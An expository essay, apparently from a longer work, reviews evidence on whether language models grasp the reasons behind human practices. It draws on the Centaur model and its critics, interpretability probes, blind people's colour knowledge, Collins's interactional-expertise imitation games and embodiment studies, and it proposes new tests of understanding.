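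The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that the researchers did not give the same tasks to people, and points out that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. This is a good objection to the claim that no human would make such mistakes, since plenty of people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but can't write one. It is a weaker defence of the models, which got more than a quarter of the yes-or-no questions wrong.

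Later models have related problems. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list the acceptable answers. On its simplest kind of problem, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging. At listing, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.08 lower. The researchers had turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning for this comparison.

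*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small models on problems about competition between firms. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy nearly 30% of the time but almost never carried it out. GPT-5-mini did better, and in one version of the test it carried out the right strategy as often as it described it.

A model's clear explanation of what a wake is for is therefore weak evidence that it would notice a toast in bad taste. Testing that would require showing it toasts and checking whether it can tell which ones are in bad taste.

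### Centaur and its critics

Centaur is a much more direct attempt to predict human behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in a 2024 preprint, and *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2025. The team further trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The experiments included gambling, memory tasks and learning to sort objects into categories. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, reports that Centaur predicted people's responses better than existing psychological models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

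Bowers nevertheless calls it "absurd". O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that Bowers and his colleagues found Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and could be prompted to react in a millisecond. Bowers compared Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which may show the same time but work differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise argues that Centaur's human-like output does not establish that it shares people's mental processes.

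*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) identifies a failure more closely related to reasons. Centaur predicts a person's next choice well from their earlier ones, but behaves less like people when it makes all the choices itself. In one experiment, participants choose freely between two options, either once or six times. Trying the less familiar option makes more sense with six choices, because what participants learn can guide later ones. The options may look the same in both cases, and only the reason to explore differs. People's behaviour reflected this difference, but Centaur's own choices did not.

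Other critics suspected Centaur of using shortcuts, such as noticing that someone who has pressed the left button five times will probably press it again. Two groups found that it kept most of its accuracy without the task instructions, or with nothing but the person's past choices. Each group had tested only four experiments, so Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on the same data and examined 27 experiments, removing one kind of information after another:

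1. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance.
2. The researchers then replaced the details of what participants saw and what happened after each choice with vague phrases such as "some points". The models now did slightly worse than chance.
3. With only the past choices left, they did worse still.

This is strong evidence against the simplest shortcut. The models used what the participants had seen, and the details removed in the second step accounted for 75.7% of the total loss. But the first step, which removed the instructions, raises a problem for the view that the models grasped what the participants were trying to do, because the instructions told the participants their aim. The models could sometimes have inferred the aim from what remained, just as a person who sees that a choice earned ten points can guess that points are good.

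The models also had trouble with experiments they had not been trained on. On eighteen such experiments, only three of Oh and Gobet's fourteen models did better than the best model without the special training. Oh and Gobet suggest using such models to estimate how predictable people are in an experiment, so that psychologists can see how much their own theories leave unexplained. They do not regard the models as theories of the mind.

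Binz's defence of Centaur is also fairly modest. He told O'Grady that researchers could use it to try out experiments before recruiting people or to develop new theories. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), another critical paper, notes that he and his colleagues first presented Centaur as a truly unified model of human cognition but softened this claim in *Nature*.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) provides some support for the modest version. Researchers looked for theories in choices that Centaur had simulated and found that such theories can also hold for people. The task was close to those in Centaur's training, gave no feedback and consisted of independent choices. The paper recommends using human participants for less familiar tasks. With this method, researchers still have to find the reasons for the choices Centaur simulates.

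### Looking inside a model

If Block is right that inner workings matter, researchers should look at them. They can compare the numbers that represent angry and calm texts in a language model and find a direction in which the two sets differ. A *probe* is a simple formula that estimates how angry a text is from those numbers. In *steering*, researchers shift the numbers along that direction and see whether the model's writing becomes angrier.

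*Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that the directions for emotions are consistent across texts, languages and stages of a model's processing. Steering produced an average shift of roughly 50% even in Hindi, where it was least effective.

A successful probe is weak evidence on its own. In the orbit networks, the forces could be calculated with an R² of about 0.9 even from the network that mainly fitted ellipses. As Vafa and colleagues point out, many different things may be readable from the same numbers, and a probe doesn't show which of them the model uses. Researchers also find only what they think to probe for. Steering is better evidence, because it shows that changing the numbers changes what the model does.

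Even successful steering doesn't show that a model feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) explains that human writing already contains the relations between fear, anger, joy and shame, so we would expect a model that predicts writing to represent and use those relations. Evidence that a model has its own emotions would have to involve states that track what has happened to the model. The findings are therefore more relevant to whether models understand emotions than to whether they have them.

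Finding a direction for one emotion in a model does not show that the model grasps the reasons for that emotion. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) examines six emotions together, using directions from both text and images, because successfully transferring single directions between models does not establish that a group of related concepts keeps its structure. A model's grief direction might also respond to little more than black clothes and lilies. To show that the model grasps the reasons for grief, researchers would have to show that it connects the grief to a death, and the death to what the mourners do next.

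*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) offers a way to grade such evidence using three tiers of understanding. A model reaches the first tier if it connects the different appearances of one thing, as when the same internal feature responds to a wake, a wreath and a letter of condolence. The second tier requires it to keep track of facts, such as whose brother has died. The third requires it to replace a collection of memorised facts with a compact principle. Block's table would reach none of these tiers.

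Beckmann and Queloz think such findings make it hard to maintain that language models merely imitate. They also emphasise that a model uses many mechanisms side by side. It might therefore answer one question about mourning by applying a principle and the next by repeating a memorised phrase, so finding the principle inside the model would not prove that the model had used it in any particular answer.

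### Two families who take off their shoes

The most useful test would change the reason for a practice but not its appearance. For example, guests of two families, the Bergs and the Raos, might all take off their shoes at the door. The Bergs want to protect a pale carpet, while the Raos have a shrine in the front room and consider shoes disrespectful there. On an ordinary day, film of the two hallways would show the same behavior, and a model that had learned only that guests take off their shoes would predict it correctly in both homes.

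| What happens | At the Bergs' | At the Raos' |
|---|---|---|
| A guest arrives in muddy boots | Shoes off | Shoes off |
| A guest arrives in shoes straight from the box | Shoes may stay on | Shoes off |
| The carpets are away for cleaning | Shoes may stay on | Shoes off |
| The shrine has moved to a grandmother's flat | No shrine to move | Shoes may stay on |

A model should get credit on the new-shoes question only if it is right about both families. Otherwise it could get half marks by always telling guests to take their shoes off. Researchers could tell the model each family's reason and test whether it applies them, which would detect the kind of failure that Mancoridis and colleagues found. In a harder version, they would show the model film of the two homes, including a few unusual days, and have it infer the reasons.

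The answers would have to come from the families, because customs often outlast the reasons for them. The Raos might keep taking off their shoes after the shrine was gone because walking in with shoes on now felt wrong. A model that based its prediction on the shrine alone would then give the wrong answer. It would need information about both how the custom began with the shrine and how much the shrine still mattered to them.

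If a model passed, researchers could look for an internal representation of the Bergs' concern about the carpet and use steering to weaken that representation. If the model's predictions had relied on that concern, the model should then assign a lower probability to the Bergs allowing new shoes but not muddy boots, while its answers about the Raos should stay the same.

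## What do people learn about practices they cannot take part in?

A model that gave the wrong answer about the Raos' shoes might need better training, or it might need the experience of having a home. It is hard to tell which by testing only models, but we can also study people who live or work among others whose activities they can't share or don't take part in. People born blind hear about colour every day without seeing it, rather like Mary in her black-and-white room, and a sociologist can spend decades with physicists without doing any physics. If such people understand as much as insiders do, a person can understand a practice without taking part in it.

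### Sorting animals by touch and hearsay

The philosopher John Locke thought a blind man could learn to say that marigolds are yellow while believing that "yellow" described their texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested what blind people know about how animals look. They gave 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or in print. The participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For every pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put the two in the same pile, then correlated the groups' results.

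They also scored how easily sighted people could describe their piles. The score rises when people use few words and agree on them.

| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How easy it was to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, which takes only a word or two to describe. If they had mainly remembered what sighted people told them, they should have done best on it.

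Their mistakes suggest that they were working out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is:

- Between 30% and 50% of the blind participants said that elephants, rhinos and hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Nearly all the sighted participants said they have skin.
- Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot. But 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.
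- Blind people were much more likely to say that sharks have scales (55% against 20%), which follows from sharks being fish. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

This method works badly for colour, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white but are not closely related. It is still impressive, because most participants had probably never touched a rhino.

The poor results on colour may have other causes. Blind people can learn what "round" means by touch, so a description of a shape may tell them more than a description of a colour. Kim and colleagues admit that they cannot fully rule this out. People may also rarely mention an animal's colour, because their listeners can see it. The researchers knew of no evidence for this, but if it is true, colour is a simple example of the gaps in testimony that should cause problems for language models.

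### Why two bananas match

Blind people may not know an object's colour but still understand why objects of its kind tend to share one or not. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), by Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, describes an older comparison in which every sighted participant called bananas yellow and polar bears white, but only half the blind participants did. Yet blind people know that two bananas are probably the same colour, and why, according to the National Eye Institute's 2021 summary of a later study by Kim, Bedny and two colleagues. In that study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), blind and sighted people also agreed that two stop signs are more likely to match in colour than two cars. A stop sign has to be recognisable, while a car works equally well in any colour. Blind participants could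 also apply this reasoning to new objects, according to Barratt's digest for the British Psychological Society.

A blind mourner might therefore not know that her relatives were wearing black unless someone told her, but she could work out that they were probably dressed alike. The blind participants lacked some of the facts but could use the principle. Mancoridis and colleagues found the opposite in language models that could define a rhyme scheme but not produce a rhyme.

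People can also fail to use facts that they have learned only from being told. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which most of the blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately, but they did not use colour when they sorted the same foods into groups. Similarly, someone who had read that mourners throw earth on a coffin might answer a quiz question about it but not think of it when planning a burial.

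In a related task, Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in 30 pairs with similar shapes, such as a book of fairy tales and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. In each pair, having many colours helps only one object serve its purpose.

Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to objects that benefit from them. Sighted individuals' answers had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group. For blind people the figure was 0.59, and GPT-4's answers had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of individuals in either group. So GPT-4, which has no senses, came fairly close to the blind participants, though it made some strange errors, especially about scrapbooking tape.

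The task was harder when the researchers looked only at the difference in colours within each pair. Blind people's differences still correlated with sighted people's at 0.51, while GPT-4's correlated with sighted people's at 0.23, too weakly to rule out chance. GPT-4's differences correlated more strongly with those of the blind participants, at 0.60. These figures are rough because there were only 30 pairs.

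The explanations were more alike than the numbers. A blind participant said that colours in a fairy-tale book "grab a kid's attention", and GPT-4 said that colourful illustrations make the stories more engaging. But GPT-4 also justified its answer about manuals with "most I've seen", although it had never seen one. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 reasons about what colour is for or draws on a much larger memory of what people have written.

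### The sociologist who passed as a physicist

Collins thinks that an outsider can acquire a group's tacit knowledge through conversation alone. He calls this *interactional expertise*, the ability to discuss a practice as its members do without being able to carry it out. In *Expertise revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) defend the bold version of this claim, that in principle no test using only language could distinguish such a person from a practitioner.

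Collins got his expertise by talking with physicists and challenging them, not by listening quietly. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, then director of LIGO, a project to build gravitational wave detectors 4 kilometres long. Barish argued that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to nearly the level the big detectors needed, and that their extra length would make up the difference. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with "power recycling", a way of getting more light into the instrument, which the big detectors would need. It hadn't, so he asked whether the new arrangement might add new kinds of noise. Barish agreed that it might, but said this would be a technical nuisance and not a fundamental problem. Collins had found the weak point in an expert's argument, which is harder than repeating what physicists say.

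Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes two tests of his expertise. In the first, a physicist wrote seven technical questions, which Collins and a gravitational wave physicist both answered. Nine other physicists in the field then read the anonymous answers and tried to identify his. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

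In 2015 he took a longer test, with eight new questions and more people answering them. The markers gave each answer between 1 and 4 points, so the maximum was 32.

| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists familiar with his work | Marked by 2 other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational wave physicists (average) | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
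| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists (average) | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists familiar with his work (average) | 17 | 20 | 19 |

Collins did far better than scientists who worked in the same department as the specialists. He had learned more about the field from years of talking with specialists than those scientists had from careers in a neighbouring one. The last column shows that markers who didn't know the subject could hardly distinguish good answers from bad ones. Tests of AI could have the same problem, since a model's explanation of a wake might impress only people who don't hold wakes.

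The first test favoured Collins in some ways. Collins and Evans acknowledge that they banned mathematical questions, asked nothing personal, such as who had supervised his PhD, and edited out signs of his writing style. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of an earlier book by the two, objects to the ban on mathematics. The reviewer asked an experimental gravitational wave physicist, who said that mathematics was central to his work. He also thought that a physicist from another field would referee a technical paper better than a sociologist who could pass the test. The 2015 marks are some evidence against this, but Collins is only one case. Answering questions is also different from checking a calculation, and Collins says he could not do one.

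### Knowledge that goes stale

Collins's knowledge had also begun to fade, because he was spending less time with the physicists. On one question, about which kinds of noise engineers could reduce by building a detector underground, he was sure that he was right and the physicists were wrong. He thought the main problem was changes in air density, which pull slightly on the mirrors. Physicists had accepted that view ten years earlier, but had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more.

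A language model can make the same kind of mistake when its training data are out of date. Collins could catch up on the physics in a short conversation, and a model can look things up, but he found it much harder to recover his sense of whom to take seriously. When news of a possible detection arrived in September 2015, he knew roughly 20 of the 45 people whose emails he saved from the first two days. A few years earlier he would have known perhaps 40. He could read the emails but often couldn't tell how much weight to give them. Any newcomer to a family's group chat about a funeral would have this problem, since "do whatever you think best" may mean one thing from Ruth's aunt and another from her cousin.

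### Passing for sighted

Colour-blind people are a better test of whether such knowledge requires the relevant experience, since they have spent their lives among people who talk about colour. Collins, Evans and their colleagues had judges with normal colour vision question two people, one who also had normal colour vision and one who was colour-blind but pretended not to be. The judges couldn't tell which was which, according to Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008). *Experiments with interactional expertise*, the paper on these and related tests, reports that judges could detect pretenders who had not spent enough time in the relevant conversations.

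Collins and Evans then tested blind people and found them better at passing for sighted than sighted people were at passing for blind. The researchers had expected the theory to fail here, but it predicts this result, because blind people hear sighted people talk all day and most sighted people rarely talk to anyone blind.

Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) tested the idea again with stricter controls in *The Modified Imitation Game*. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they would cross a busy road, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. One blind person, pretending to be sighted, said they would make eye contact with any driver turning right. When answering as themselves, the same person mentioned slowing down when the cars alongside had already started moving, feeling for the button, and waving a hand forward to show drivers that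 a person and a guide dog were about to cross.

Three groups of judges then decided which descriptions were genuine: blind people, sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around, and sighted people who seldom met anyone blind. The percentages below are calculated from the estimates in the paper's statistical model, for a judge with no bias towards either answer. Guessing would score 50%.

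| Judges | Telling blind people from sighted pretenders | Telling sighted people from blind pretenders |
|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 68% | 55% |
| 39 sighted specialists | 63% | 58% |
| 136 other sighted people | 59% | 63% |

Each group was best at spotting people who were pretending to belong to it, and the specialists came between the other two groups on both tasks, as one would expect if working with blind people teaches a sighted person something about being blind. But ordinary sighted judges still caught the blind pretenders more often than they would have by guessing. The judges may also have used length as a crude clue, since blind people's genuine descriptions averaged 338 words and the sighted pretenders' only 184.

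The difference in length may be a sign of knowledge, because people who cross roads by ear have more to say about it. Even if a sighted person fooled every judge, she would have shown only that she can describe crossing a road blind, not that she could do it safely.

### Hearts at a fire-walk

Imitation games compare what people can say, so they would miss anything that involvement adds without changing people's answers. In *Synchronized arousal between performers and related spectators in a fire-walking ritual*, Konvalinka, Xygalatas and colleagues (2011) looked for such a difference in the body by monitoring heart rates at a ritual in Spain in which villagers walk across hot coals. The walkers' heart rhythms moved together with those of spectators related to them, but not with those of unrelated spectators.

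The relatives were only watching, so they can't have matched the walkers by making the same effort. *Groups and Emotional Arousal Mediate Neural Synchrony and Perceived Ritual Efficacy* objects that the study had no control group of people who experienced the ritual alone. People's bodies may respond in step simply because they see and hear the same things at the same time. This is a good objection to the idea that being together causes the effect, but it doesn't explain why relatives and other spectators differed, since both had come to see the fire. More likely, the relatives watched more anxiously and paid most attention when someone they loved was on the coals.

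Other evidence suggests caution in interpreting shared heart rhythms. *Audio-visual concert performances synchronize audience's heart rates* (Czepiel, Fink and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect among concert audiences, who are presumably mostly unrelated to the pianist. Relatives' experience can also differ from the walkers'. *The Fire-Walker's High* (Fischer, Xygalatas and colleagues, 2014) reports that walkers at a fire-walk in Mauritius were happier afterwards, while relatives who had watched were more tired than either the walkers or the strangers.

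The Spanish relatives may not have understood the ritual any better than a stranger did. A mother whose heart races as her son crosses the coals may know no more about why the village does this than a tourist with a good guidebook. She knows what is at stake for the family, and she would probably notice if he hesitated. But the tourist could learn that she is his mother and predict most of what she would do. The researchers were also outsiders, and they discovered something about the villagers' heart rates that the villagers could not have told them.

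People who regard feeling as part of understanding will say that the tourist has missed the main thing. The study partly supports them, because it found a bodily difference between involved and uninvolved observers. To show that this difference affects anything besides the feeling itself, researchers would have to ask both kinds of spectator about new cases, such as whether a walker who turned back halfway would be disgraced. They would then have to check whether the relatives did better after controlling for how long each person had lived in the village.

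### Dancers in a scanner

Being able to perform a movement may affect how people respond when they watch it. In 2005 Beatriz Calvo-Merino and colleagues scanned people's brains while they watched films of ballet and capoeira, a Brazilian martial art that resembles dance. Some were ballet dancers, some were capoeira experts, and some had no training in either. In both groups of experts, brain areas involved in planning movement responded more strongly to the style they could perform themselves.

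Ballet dancers have also seen far more ballet than capoeira, so familiarity could have produced this result. The team addressed this the following year in a second experiment, using ballet steps that normally only one sex performs but both see in class. The dancers' brains still responded more strongly to the steps they performed themselves.

Experience of dancing seems to add something to watching dance, but brain scans can't show whether it adds understanding. The extra brain activity might help a dancer notice that another dancer is about to fall, or it might be a by-product of practice, like a pianist's fingers twitching during someone else's recital. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reviews ways of testing whether the body's systems contribute to people's concepts, including studying people born without one of those systems.

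Research on blind people gives another reason not to infer understanding from a brain scan. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that blind and sighted people differ when they judge how similar various birds are, yet blind people's brains also have areas that specialise in living things. If people with similar brain specialisation can judge differently, the dancers might judge a performance no better than a critic, even though their brains differ. Coaches who never played at a high level often see an athlete's mistakes before the athlete does. Researchers could test this directly by showing clips of slightly faulty steps to dancers and to critics who have watched ballet for as long as the dancers have, then counting the faults each group finds.

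### Words for what bodies do

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Xu and colleagues compared how people and language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini) rated about 4,400 words on many scales. The scales included how pleasant a thing is, how much one experiences it through each sense, and how much it involves moving a part of the body, such as the hand or foot. The models matched people best on the scales that had little to do with the body, less well on the senses, and worst on movement. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on the scales related to sight.

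We would expect this if text leaves out part of what people learn by having bodies. Hauptman and colleagues' smaller study also supports this, since GPT-4's estimates of colours matched people's less closely than people's matched one another's. But the four models in the larger study are several generations old, and the gap may be smaller in current ones. Hauptman and colleagues cite other work in which models trained only on text could name the colours of common objects and correctly rate red as more like orange than like green. GPT-4 correctly gave the colour of aardvarks as brown and axolotls as pink. Smaller models sometimes called bananas green, perhaps because people are more likely to mention a banana's colour when it is unusual.

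When people rate how much they use their feet to experience a football, they are partly reporting on themselves. A model without feet has to estimate what people would say, and a bad estimate doesn't mean it doesn't know what a football is. People with different bodies can also give different ratings without misunderstanding each other. In the study of haptic compensation, people who had been blind from an early age rated how strongly words were linked to six senses, to test whether touch and the other senses make up for missing sight. If a blind woman says she knows roses mainly by their smell and thorns, her rating will differ from a sighted person's, but that is no reason to think she doesn't know what a rose is for on Valentine's Day.

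Understanding a thing's social meaning seems to depend even less on the body than knowing what it looks like. Blind people who can't see a wedding ring still know what it means to take one off during an argument. Rituals that consist largely of movement are harder to understand, and the low scores on movement would matter more for a system that had to explain why kneeling feels humble.

### A life in common

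The people in each of the human cases lack one kind of experience but have nearly all the others. People born blind have been hungry, embarrassed and scolded. They know that bright colours attract children partly because they were once children who wanted things. Collins couldn't build a detector, but he knew what it was like to have a rival, defend a budget or be wrong in front of colleagues. Touch and sight may each make up for the absence of the other even if nothing can make up for the absence of both.

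The case that comes nearest to learning with even less participation is that of a woman the neurologist Oliver Sacks called Madeleine. She had been severely disabled from birth and could take part in few ordinary activities, but she talked fluently. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, used her case against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that computers could not be intelligent without bodies like ours. Dreyfus and a colleague replied that Madeleine still had a body with a front and a back. People also talked to her. Collins and Evans admit that Sacks wrote about her for another purpose, so his account is weak evidence about how much she understood.

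Collins agreed with Lenat about bodies. He imagined a lion cub that could talk and grew up among people. It could learn what a chair is from friends who sit on chairs, even though its own knees bend the wrong way for sitting on one. On his view, a group needs suitable bodies to develop a practice, but an individual can learn about it from the group's talk. This argument supports the idea that language models can learn about human practices, since they learn from text by people who sit on chairs and bury their relatives. In 1996, however, Collins still thought that computers couldn't be intelligent, because nobody could bring them up in a society like the cub.

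Text-only GPT-4 had no body or upbringing, yet it estimated colours nearly as well as people born blind. This is evidence that a learner can get a good deal from language alone, although guessing how colourful a book is likely to be is easier than knowing what to say to a widow.

An imitation game about grief would be a better test. Bereaved judges could question someone who had lost a brother or sister, someone who had never lost anyone close, and a language model, with the last two pretending to be bereaved and differences in writing style removed. If the judges caught both pretenders by the same mistakes, those mistakes would probably come from never having been bereaved. If they caught only the model, its mistakes would come from lacking something that even people who have never been bereaved learn by living among others.
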